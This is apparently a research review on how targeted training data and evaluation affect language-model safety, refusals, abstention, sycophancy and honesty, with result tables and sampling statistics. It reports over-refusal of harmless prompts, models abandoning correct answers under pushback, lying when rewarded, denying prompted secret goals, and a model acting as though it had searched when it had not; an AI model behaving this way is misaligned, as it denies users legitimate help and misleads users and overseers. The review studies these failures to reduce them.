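| Training data | 8B model: unsafe | 8B model: false refusals | 3B model: unsafe | 3B model: false refusals |
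|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22% | 20.1% | 14% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 79% | 0.9% | 91% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 84% | 1.1% | 90% |
| Random half and borderline prompts | 7.9% | 30% | 6.8% | 52% |
| Hardest half and borderline prompts | 5.1% | 49% | 3.4% | 66% |

Without borderline prompts, the choice of half hardly mattered, because either half made the models refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. With borderline prompts, the hardest half prevented more unsafe responses than the random half but caused many more false refusals. A developer could make a similar trade by keeping the random half and using fewer borderline prompts. On the 8B model, a straight line between the two random-half results gives about 58% false refusals at an unsafe-response rate of 5.1%, compared with 49% for the hardest half. The hardest prompts may therefore offer a slightly better trade,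 but the real relationship probably isn't linear, and the gap could easily disappear.

Selecting data to improve something else can also change a model's refusals. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) compares ways of choosing fine-tuning data under an equal budget. Choosing examples by loss, which measures how badly the model predicts them, weakened the model's refusal of harmful prompts relative to random sampling. Choosing by loss or by quality also made the model less willing to answer harmless prompts.

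### The same prompts with different responses

The choice of responses can matter much more than the choice of prompts. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs in seven ways for the same 10,000 safety prompts. They started with six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, already trained on a mix of general and safety demonstrations, and used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each set of pairs. They also ran a parallel experiment with 10,000 general prompts.

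The table shows averages over the six models. The general score is average accuracy on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The unsafe-response rate is the share of 100 harmful prompts for which GPT-4o gave the model's response the worst possible harm rating.

| Better response against worse response | General score | Unsafe-response rate | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
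| Human-chosen response against the model's own | 56% | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's response against the model's own | 56% | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's response against the model's own | 57% | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best against worst from six similar models | 56% | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 57% | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best against worst from 11 models | 56% | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best against worst of the model's own | 56% | 14% | 1–29% |

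A reward model picked the best and worst responses. For all six models, pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the lowest unsafe-response rate. The general scores were almost identical whatever the source of the responses. But the general scores and unsafe-response rates come from different training runs on different prompts, so they don't show that any single model became less safe while its average general score stayed the same. Preference training also tends to have little effect on tests of knowledge, and a win-rate might have shown a difference between the sources.

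Wang and colleagues think the outside responses failed because they were too easy to tell apart from the model's own. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's almost perfectly. During DPO training on those pairs, the loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps. The model could achieve this by favouring GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about danger. When both responses came from the same model, they were harder to tell apart and the loss fell slowly. Pairs that were too similar also worked poorly, and safety was best when the two responses were moderately hard to tell apart.

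It is still unclear what made the outside responses recognizable. Wang and colleagues tried matching the average lengths of the two responses, removing odd formatting, and keeping only pairs that were equally relevant to the prompt. The unsafe-response rate was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, respectively. With only 100 test prompts, chance could explain all of these differences.

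Poor labels may be part of the problem. In the three worst sets, the outside response always counted as better, and nobody checked whether it was safer. The sets that used a reward model to choose between several models' responses did much better, although their responses also came from different sources.

These results suggest that rules that do well on average scores may do poorly on safety. DeltaQwen, which always prefers a larger model's answer to a smaller one's, had the best average under DPO in the trial by Melikidze and colleagues, but a similar shortcut was among the worst choices here.

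The choice of responses also matters for demonstrations. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When asked directly, these models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as ordinary chat models, yet they complied with most of the harmful ones. Telling one 8-billion-parameter model to judge the request first reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 83% to 51%.

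The team then wrote 1,000 demonstrations in which the model restates the request, judges whether it is harmful, and only then solves the problem or stops. They drew the 900 harmful prompts at random from an existing collection, so any advantage comes from the responses. The table gives results for the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Complied with harmful requests | Answered harmless XSTest questions |
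|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 100% |
| 1,000 from SafeChain | 72% | 99% |
| 40,000 from SafeChain | 72% | 99% |
| 1,000 from STAR-1 | 18% | 78% |
| 1,000 from R1-ACT | 10% | 88% |

SafeChain consists of a reasoning model's ordinary answers, filtered to keep the safe ones. Using 40 times as many of them made no difference. STAR-1's responses reason about a written safety policy. R1-ACT's explicit judgement step worked even better on this model, as one would expect if the model already had a concept of a dangerous request.

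Without the 100 harmless examples in R1-ACT, the 8-billion-parameter model answered only 25% of the harmless XSTest questions. Including them raised that to 88%, while compliance with harmful requests rose only from 8% to 10%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, compliance with harmful requests rose more, from 4% to 17%.

### Finding the labels that matter

Careful selection is of little use if unsafe responses are labelled as preferred or safe ones as rejected. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge 92,840 pairs from two popular public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the preferred responses were unsafe, often because annotators had chosen the less harmful of two harmful answers. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. When one prompt asked for a senator's home address, the rejected response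 was the refusal.

Only 10,931 pairs, or 12%, have a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. A random sample of 10,000 raw pairs would contain fewer than 1,200 of these, even though nearly every prompt might look relevant to safety. This may also help explain why human-chosen responses did poorly in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where they came from a version of the same SafeRLHF data. Kumar and colleagues trained only on cleaned pairs, so they didn't measure how much the cleaning helped.

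In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model's judgement of safety depends heavily on a small share of its labels. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs and used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 features related to safety. They ranked the pairs by how strongly these features marked the preferred response as safer. To test how much the top-ranked pairs mattered, they reversed some of the labels and trained new reward models. The table shows how the larger model, with 3 billion parameters, scored on the safety and chat sections of a standard test.

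| Labels reversed | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random 0.5% | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| Top-ranked 0.5% | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| Random 5% | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Top-ranked 5% | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing about 500 top-ranked labels lowered the safety score far more than reversing 5,000 random ones, and the damage did not show up in the chat score. This doesn't mean that 500 good pairs would be enough to teach safety, because a reversed label trains the reward model to prefer the wrong response, which is much worse than leaving the pair out. The result better supports paying a second annotator to check the top-ranked pairs.

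Removing bad pairs helped much less. When Shi and colleagues dropped the lowest-ranked 4%, the safety score rose from 94.9 to 96.5, and from 92.3 to 94.2 on a smaller model. Random removals gave the smaller model scores from 91.2 to 93.0, so part of its gain could be chance. Removing more than 4% didn't help further, perhaps because the ranking also puts some useful borderline cases near the bottom.

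### Easy pairs first

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the order of their cleaned pairs in training matters. For each prompt, they compared the model's own answer with the safe and unsafe responses in the pair. They called a pair easy if the answer was closer in meaning to the safe response, and hard if it was closer to the unsafe one.

In one version, training draws at random from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and gradually grows. In another, training runs in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and after each stage the current model replaces the frozen copy in the DPO loss. The full method, Staged-Competence, combines the two. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 whose safety training other developers had removed. The table shows averages over these models, with three training runs each.

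| Training method | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Harmful responses on three safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 86.2% | 23.5% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | 86.2% | 13.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 88.1% | 19.1% |
| Three stages, growing pool within each | 88.0% | 9.9% |

Random order and the growing pool gave identical accuracy on held-out pairs, but the growing pool led to about 40% fewer harmful responses. Accuracy on pairs like those in the training data therefore seems to be a poor guide to how a model will respond to new kinds of harmful request. The full method also reduced the average success rate of five types of jailbreak from 37% to 21%. False refusals on XSTest stayed below 2%, though scores on a standard knowledge test fell by one to three points.

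The growing pool changes more than the order. After a fraction u of the training steps, it contains roughly the easiest √u of the pairs. A pair at position d in the ranking, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, joins when u = d². Compared with an average pair, training then uses it

$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = 2(1-d)$$

times as often. The easiest pairs therefore appear about twice as often as average, and the hardest hardly at all. Some of the benefit might come from playing down the hardest pairs, which is the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues tried. Drawing pairs with these same weights in random order would separate the two effects.

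Staged-Competence helped much less with models that still had their original safety training. These models gave harmful responses to at most 6.7% of the prompts on any of the three tests with ordinary DPO, and at most 4.9% with Staged-Competence.

Kumar and colleagues also compared rare and common categories of harm. The rare categories, which each made up less than 5% of the training data, together accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. After training in random order, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in the rare categories and 16.5% in the common ones. Staged-Competence reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. The proportional reductions were almost the same, at 75% and 73%, so the method didn't help rare categories in particular, although Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the rate fell further in the rare categories in absolute terms,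 by 22 percentage points against 12.

The higher failure rate in rare categories fits the idea that each kind of danger needs its own examples, but the pattern doesn't hold for every category. Fraud made up 2.5% of the training prompts and had a failure rate of 36% after training in random order. Child sexual abuse made up only 0.9%, but the models never failed on it. Illegal activity made up 26% and still had a failure rate of 22%. Some rare categories, such as political campaigning and unqualified professional advice, also contain requests whose harm is harder to recognise. Replacing some illegal-activity pairs with the same number of fraud pairs would show how much of the gap comes from too few examples.

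## Experiments on honesty in unusual cases

A request for a nerve agent recipe is dangerous whichever model receives it, so developers can reuse a good collection of dangerous prompts. But a fixed list can't capture the questions a model should answer with "I don't know", because those differ from model to model. A question about an obscure village bridge may be beyond one model and easy for the next, and training the second model to say "I don't know" would make it less honest. False premises are less of a problem because they are false for every model, although the model still has to know that they are.

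### Why labels can reward a confident guess

Suppose a user asks when the bridge opened. One response is "It opened in 1887 and is built of local sandstone." The other is "I don't know when it opened, but the county archive may have a record." The date is a guess with a 10% chance of being right. An annotator who looks it up will prefer the first response only if the date is correct. An annotator who doesn't might prefer it 80% of the time, because it seems more useful. If annotators look up one answer in five, the share of labels that favour the guess is

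$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.66$$

Collecting ten times as many labels the same way would only measure the same mistaken preference more precisely. Annotators would have to look up about 43% of the answers before the labels began to favour the honest response. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might do better to pay for checking answers than for more prompts.

Automatic grading can create the same incentive. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard reinforcement learning rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right scores 2q − 1 points on average, which is better than the −1 for "I don't know" whenever q is above 0. TruthRL, a method for teaching models when to abstain, gives 0 points for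 "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average only if q is above 50%.

### Teaching models to admit ignorance

*Alignment for Honesty*, an early study, reported that training made models much more honest by the study's own measures. R-Tuning, another early method, starts by testing the model on a large set of questions with known answers. The correct answer stays in the training data if the model gets the question right, and is replaced with "I don't know" if it gets it wrong. The model then trains on this data, so the data is specific to the questions that model could answer at the time.

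In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added a selection step. From the questions the model got wrong, they chose those whose training effect was closest to the average effect of learning to answer "I don't know". From the questions it got right, they chose those it answered most reliably. They used 5,000 examples for multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and 10,000 for trivia (TriviaQA), with four unknown questions for every known one. The table shows the percentages of questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly and incorrectly; it declined to answer the rest. The last column shows how the models trained on trivia performed on real search-engine questions.

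| Treatment | Multiple choice: right / wrong | Trivia: right / wrong | Search questions: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 / 33.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| Instruction to admit ignorance, no training | 50.0 / 17.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| Random questions with correct answers | 69.5 / 30.5 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 21.0 / 48.5 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 | 56.6 / 28.3 | 25.1 / 74.9 |
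| GRAIT | 50.4 / 6.9 | 55.3 / 18.3 | 21.9 / 38.8 |

Training with GRAIT led to far fewer wrong answers than training on the same number of random questions with ordinary answers, which supports the claim about rare cases. But it also lowered the share of right answers on multiple-choice questions by 19 percentage points, and its benefit shrank on unfamiliar questions. On search questions, telling the untrained model to admit ignorance produced about as few wrong answers as GRAIT and kept nine percentage points more of the right ones. The R-Tuning model never declined to answer a search question.

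The choice of known questions mattered as much as the choice of unknown ones. When Zhu and colleagues picked the known questions at random, wrong answers on the multiple-choice test rose from 6.9% to 20.5%, and right answers from 50.4% to 61.4%. They suspect that random known questions were too similar to the unknown ones, so the model was trained toward opposite behaviour on nearly identical questions.

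It is hard to tell from such figures whether GRAIT made the model better at recognising what it doesn't know or just more cautious. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about. A fair comparison therefore requires both models to answer the same share of questions.

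They made that comparison with TruthRL, using three models and three sets of factual questions. The alternative was a simple filter that left the original model unchanged and withheld its least certain answers. To measure certainty, they sampled several answers to each question and checked whether the answers agreed in meaning. About 84% of the questions that TruthRL models declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 85% for the filter. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly, not from better choices about which questions to decline.

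Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. With the same share of questions answered, this combination had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL on average and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning. It needs no training examples of "I don't know", and a developer can adjust its caution at any time. For plain factual questions, such a classifier may be a better choice than targeted abstention data. The experiments didn't cover false premises or questions with missing details, where the classifier might not work.

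### Which answers to rewrite

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared selected and random examples directly. They estimated each fine-tuning example's effect on how likely four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters were to abstain on 300 unanswerable questions. They then changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning dataset by counting the examples twice, deleting them, or replacing their responses with an admission that the model can't answer.

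Luo and colleagues found that counting selected examples twice or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the responses in those examples made the models abstain much more often on unanswerable questions, and the effect was larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote random examples. The gains were concentrated on the two types they had targeted, questions with false premises and questions with no known answer. Rewriting random examples produced a more general tendency to abstain.

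The comparison with random examples is weak, however. Most questions in a general dataset have an answer, so rewriting random responses often teaches the model to decline questions it should answer. A developer would more likely draw at random from unanswerable questions. The closest test of that approach rewrote the examples that looked most unanswerable based on the model's internal activity. This helped much less than rewriting the examples chosen by influence, probably because many of the seemingly unanswerable examples already had suitable responses. The useful examples seem to be those whose current responses teach the model to bluff.

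When Luo and colleagues applied the method to dangerous requests, the side effects were worse. On a 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting selected examples raised the score on one test of harmful jailbreaks from 79% to 88%, compared with 80% for rewriting random examples. But the score on XSTest fell from 52% to 25%, while random rewriting left it at 50%. They report no side effects this severe for abstention.

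(Refusing danger and admitting ignorance may still be related inside a model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Joad and colleagues, who found distinct internal patterns for different kinds of refusal. Strengthening any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.)

All of these experiments used demonstrations or reinforcement learning, so none compares targeted with random preference pairs for abstention or false premises. Preference training can cause needless abstention. In *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO chose "Cannot be determined" on 86.5% of science questions where that option was never correct, compared with 7.1% for the original model.

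### When better models abstain less

Some training improves accuracy while making models worse at recognising questions they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, with the dog's weight left out. The collection includes parts of CoCoNot, an earlier set of about 1,000 mostly machine-written prompts that a model shouldn't comply with.

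Kirichenko and colleagues followed one 8-billion-parameter model through its training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved both accuracy and abstention on most kinds of question. But on questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply during fine-tuning, possibly because the data contained few such questions. If so, adding them would be a good use of targeted data, but Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test this. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, then reduced abstention, as expected from the scoring arithmetic.

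Training for long reasoning had a similar effect. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the chat models they came from, even on mathematics and science. One of them, s1.1, became more accurate when it could reason for longer, but its abstention stayed level or fell. These models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could detect internally that a problem was unsolvable without stating this in their answers. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and chat models, which suggests that models sometimes fail to abstain even when they are able to.

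*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions from supplied documents. It altered the documents or questions in 176 ways, for example by making two revenue figures contradict each other. Slight alterations left a question answerable, but after larger ones the model should decline and give the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 73% of cases with a single passage but only 36% with several documents. GPT-4o rarely answered a question it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones.

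At every size, versions of OLMo 2 trained with DPO declined more accurately than versions with only supervised fine-tuning. The largest gain, at 7 billion parameters, was more than threefold, but that was also the only size at which DPO didn't improve the models' answers. Muhamed and colleagues didn't vary the content of the preference pairs, so their results don't show whether targeted data caused the gains.

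Neither test covers a model that knows the truth but states something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test for this in *The MASK Benchmark* by asking about each fact twice, once neutrally to establish what the model believes and once in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release. They count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's stated belief, so honest mistakes don't count. Across 1,500 cases, none of the 30 models was openly honest more than 46% of the time.

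Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A higher accuracy score is therefore no evidence of honesty, though the correlation doesn't show that extra computing caused the dishonesty, since developers also train their larger models on different data. The results from all three benchmarks cover models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how current models compare.

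### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

The best evidence on preference pairs concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that simple synthetic data could reduce it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary preference data could greatly increase it.

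They asked Olmo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." They measured how often the model abandoned its correct answer and averaged that rate over 11 objections.

| DPO training | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| All Olmo 3 pairs | 32% |
| Only pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-0.6B | 35% |
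| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

Nearly half of Olmo 3's pairs prefer the larger Qwen model's response to the smaller one's. This is the DeltaQwen rule, so a rule that did very well on average scores can still make a model less honest under pressure. (Reversing the labels isn't a practical remedy, since it trains the model to imitate the worse responses.)

The preference pairs look harmless. Only 11 of about 260,000 involve a user correcting a fact, and none of those shows the model wrongly giving in. When one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise and the other did not, the accepting response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

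Blank and colleagues explain the effect through the DPO loss. If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the score that best accounts for the labels is

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{preferred model}}(y)}{p_{\text{rejected model}}(y)}$$

for any response y. The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, so by this measure giving in earns about log 22.5 ≈ 3.1 points, even though no pair contains an example of it. In tests with 15 combinations of models, this log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained model became.

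Targeting individual pairs made almost no difference. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy didn't reduce it. Training on 25,000 pairs chosen to increase sycophancy raised it by less than 3 points compared with training on 25,000 random pairs under one set of training settings, and not at all under another. This direct comparison of targeted and random preference pairs on an honesty problem counts against targeting. But the comparison only tested making sycophancy worse, using pairs selected from a pool with no examples of the behaviour, so it doesn't show how well a developer could do by writing pairs in which the model politely stands by a correct answer.

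Changing the source of the responses worked better. When GPT-4.1 chose the better response from a varied pool of models, DPO caused an increase less than half as large. Sycophancy fell slightly during the development of Tülu 3, which used only pairs judged this way.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes how to build preference pairs against sycophancy. Each trivia question appears in two prompts, one where the user asserts a wrong answer and one where the user asserts the right one, so a model can't succeed by always disagreeing. A control group uses the same prompts with shuffled labels. This can show whether the labels matter, but showing whether these prompts are worth collecting would require a comparison with random prompts.

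Even well-targeted preference pairs may not change behaviour. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers used people's responses to infer when a model should endorse a user's actions, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs with DPO. The training statistics improved, but the model became no less sycophantic on one of the two datasets. Menezes and colleagues had the same problem with refusals.

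### Training models to report their own mistakes

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between models' descriptions of how they would act and what they did. The models almost always denied being sycophantic.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make GPT-4.1 more honest by training it on 770 demonstrations based on 385 school-level questions. In each demonstration, the model answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Half of the first answers are deliberately false. They tested GPT-4.1 before and after this training on long tasks in which its instructions included a secret goal and told it not to reveal that goal. Before training, it always denied having one. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted it, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where there was no secret goal.

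That is remarkable generalisation from a small dataset, and it depended heavily on the details of the data. Most of the benefit disappeared when the false answers appeared only as context and the model was trained only on admitting that they were false. Li and colleagues also used very difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to admit that those answers were wrong mostly failed to produce honesty elsewhere, while training it to stand by them, since it believed them, worked much better. A developer who picked examples by checking answers against an encyclopedia, without checking the model's beliefs, could therefore choose the wrong ones.

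The training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow the developer's instruction when a user's conflicted with it. The rate fell from 72% to 61%, a side effect of learning to give false answers. The model pursued its secret goals as often as before, so the training only made them easier to discover. Those goals came from the prompt, and a goal that a model had acquired in training might be harder for it to report. Li and colleagues mainly compared the trained model with the original GPT-4.1, so it is unclear how much of the gain 770 ordinary examples would have produced.

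Models can falsely confess to bad behaviour, just as they can wrongly refuse harmless requests. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to traits nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, in response to 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. A confession rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate for models that were not trained to have the trait.

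A model can also learn to attempt corrections more often without getting better at them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on data in which 10% to 90% of the examples showed a model noticing an error and starting again. They then pushed these versions off topic by interfering with their internal activity. Versions trained on more of these examples tried to correct themselves more often, but their attempts were no more successful, perhaps because the interference continued throughout.

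## How rare failures are measured

Most of the experiments described so far measure safety by counting bad answers on a few hundred prompts or fewer. That is enough when a model fails on a third of the prompts, but it reveals much less when failures are rare, which is where targeted data is supposed to help.

### What counting can detect

If a model's true unsafe-response rate is p and its answers are independent, the chance that it refuses n harmful prompts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably possible:

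$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all n prompts in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a perfect score on 100 prompts, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

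Comparing two models takes far more. Suppose their true rates are p₁ and p₂, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of prompts that each model must answer is about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate would require about 470,000 prompts per model. One model would then fail about 47 times and the other about 24 times. The precision of the comparison depends on the number of failures, so the hundreds of thousands of refusals add almost nothing to it.

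Studies of safety data use much smaller tests. Wang and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts to compare sources of preference pairs, Meta used 210 borderline prompts for Llama 2, and StrongREJECT, a widely used collection, has 313 harmful requests. For each test size, the table shows the highest failure rate still possible after a perfect score, and how far the rate would have to fall from four starting points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

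| Prompts per model | Limit if none fail | From 50% to | From 20% to | From 10% to | From 5% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 31% | 7% | 1% | impossible |
| 210 | 1.4% | 37% | 10% | 3% | under 1% |
| 313 | 1.0% | 39% | 12% | 4% | 1% |

With 100 prompts, even a fall in the failure rate from 5% to zero would usually go undetected. If two models are equally safe, each failure is equally likely to come from either one, so five failures would all come from the same model 2 × (½)⁵ ≈ 6% of the time. At least six failures, all from the same model, are needed to meet the usual 5% threshold for significance.

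On a single model, the test that Wang and colleagues used could easily distinguish the worst source of pairs from the best (57% against 14%), but it couldn't reliably distinguish the second best from the best (22% against 14%). Meta's 210 prompts were just enough to detect its rise in false refusals from 15% to 27%. When Gupta and colleagues trained without borderline prompts, the unsafe-response rate was 2.1% for the model trained on the hardest jailbreaks and 3.1% for the one trained on random jailbreaks. Detecting a difference that small would take about 4,000 prompts per model.

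(These figures treat the two models' answers as separate samples. Giving both models the same prompts can make a test somewhat more sensitive, while using many near-identical prompts makes it less so.)

### Hard prompts and real frequencies

To measure rare failures, developers can test a model on prompts that are likely to cause them. If the model fails on 20% of these prompts, about 200 prompts per model are enough to detect a halving of that rate. Developers also get examples of failures to study and train on. But the 20% depends on how the prompts were chosen, so it doesn't show how often the model will fail in use.

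In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested models on hard prompts, which were real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They compared the results with rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT after release, for four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and nine categories of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The hard prompts gave the right direction of change in 7 of those cases, about as many as expected by chance.

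Three of the six misses were on extremism. No model failed on any of the hard prompts in that category, but the real failure rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses. The ratio between the two measures also varies. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence and on none of those about non-violent wrongdoing, yet its real failure rates were similar, at about 14 and 11 per 100,000.

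Williams and colleagues did better with ordinary conversations. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response for another model to grade. This method predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases. Its predictions can still be badly wrong when the simulation differs from the real product. One odd behaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched, was 21 times as common as predicted.

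Random samples of conversations, however, must be very large to catch rare failures. With about 700,000 real responses, Williams and colleagues could reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of them. The rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004%, but they assumed they would need ten examples to recognise a new problem, and they allowed for up to ten such problems. They also point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

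### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines the two approaches. A researcher samples where failures are common, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for having looked there. For a single prompt, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here y₁ to y_k are responses from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, q is the probability that the copy assigns to a response, and p is the probability that the original model assigns to the same response. A judge sets h to 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise.

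Suppose a model has only two harmful answers to some request. It gives answer A with probability 0.00008 and answer B with probability 0.00002, so its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An unsafe copy gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.2. Each A therefore has a weight of 0.00008/0.4 = 0.0002, and each B has a weight of 0.0001. In 100 responses from the copy, the researcher might see 45 As and 18 Bs, which gives

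$$\hat{P} = \frac{45 \times 0.0002 + 18 \times 0.0001}{100} = 0.000108$$

That estimate is within 8% of the true value. With 100 responses from the original model, the researcher would see no failures 99% of the time.

The method fails if the copy gives an answer much less often than the original does. Suppose there is also an answer C, which the original gives with probability 0.0001 and the copy with probability 0.00001. The true rate is now 0.0002, but 100 responses from the copy would almost certainly not include C, so the estimate would be about half the true rate. If C appeared once, its weight of 10 would raise the estimate to about 0.1, 500 times too high. The estimate is right on average, but in any one test it is far more likely to be too low than too high.

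Researchers can use the same idea to sample prompts. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Each day the company draws a sample that favours widely viewed and risky-looking posts, then divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection. A chat model's developer could do the same with user prompts, and Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for very rare failures.

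Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used importance sampling to compare models whose scores look almost perfect. They made about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily. In one problem, 82% of a model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers therefore started with random versions, noted which values caused errors, and then sampled those values more often. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer answers than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. If harmful answers cluster in the same way, a similar search could compare models' safety using far fewer answers, though harmful requests don't follow neat templates.

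### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers. To show why it was necessary, they first gave five small models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak. Each model answered each request once greedily, always choosing the most probable next word, and then 10,000 more times with ordinary random sampling.

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
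|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test can't rank the last four models, which failed on between one and five requests each, but repeated sampling shows large differences between them. Angell and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. A study that compares training datasets using one answer per prompt could therefore pick the wrong one.

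A request counts in the last column whether the model answered it harmfully once or 5,000 times, so the 74.0% doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B is usually unsafe. To compare risks properly, researchers need the probability of a harmful answer to each request, which importance sampling can estimate without generating 10,000 answers.

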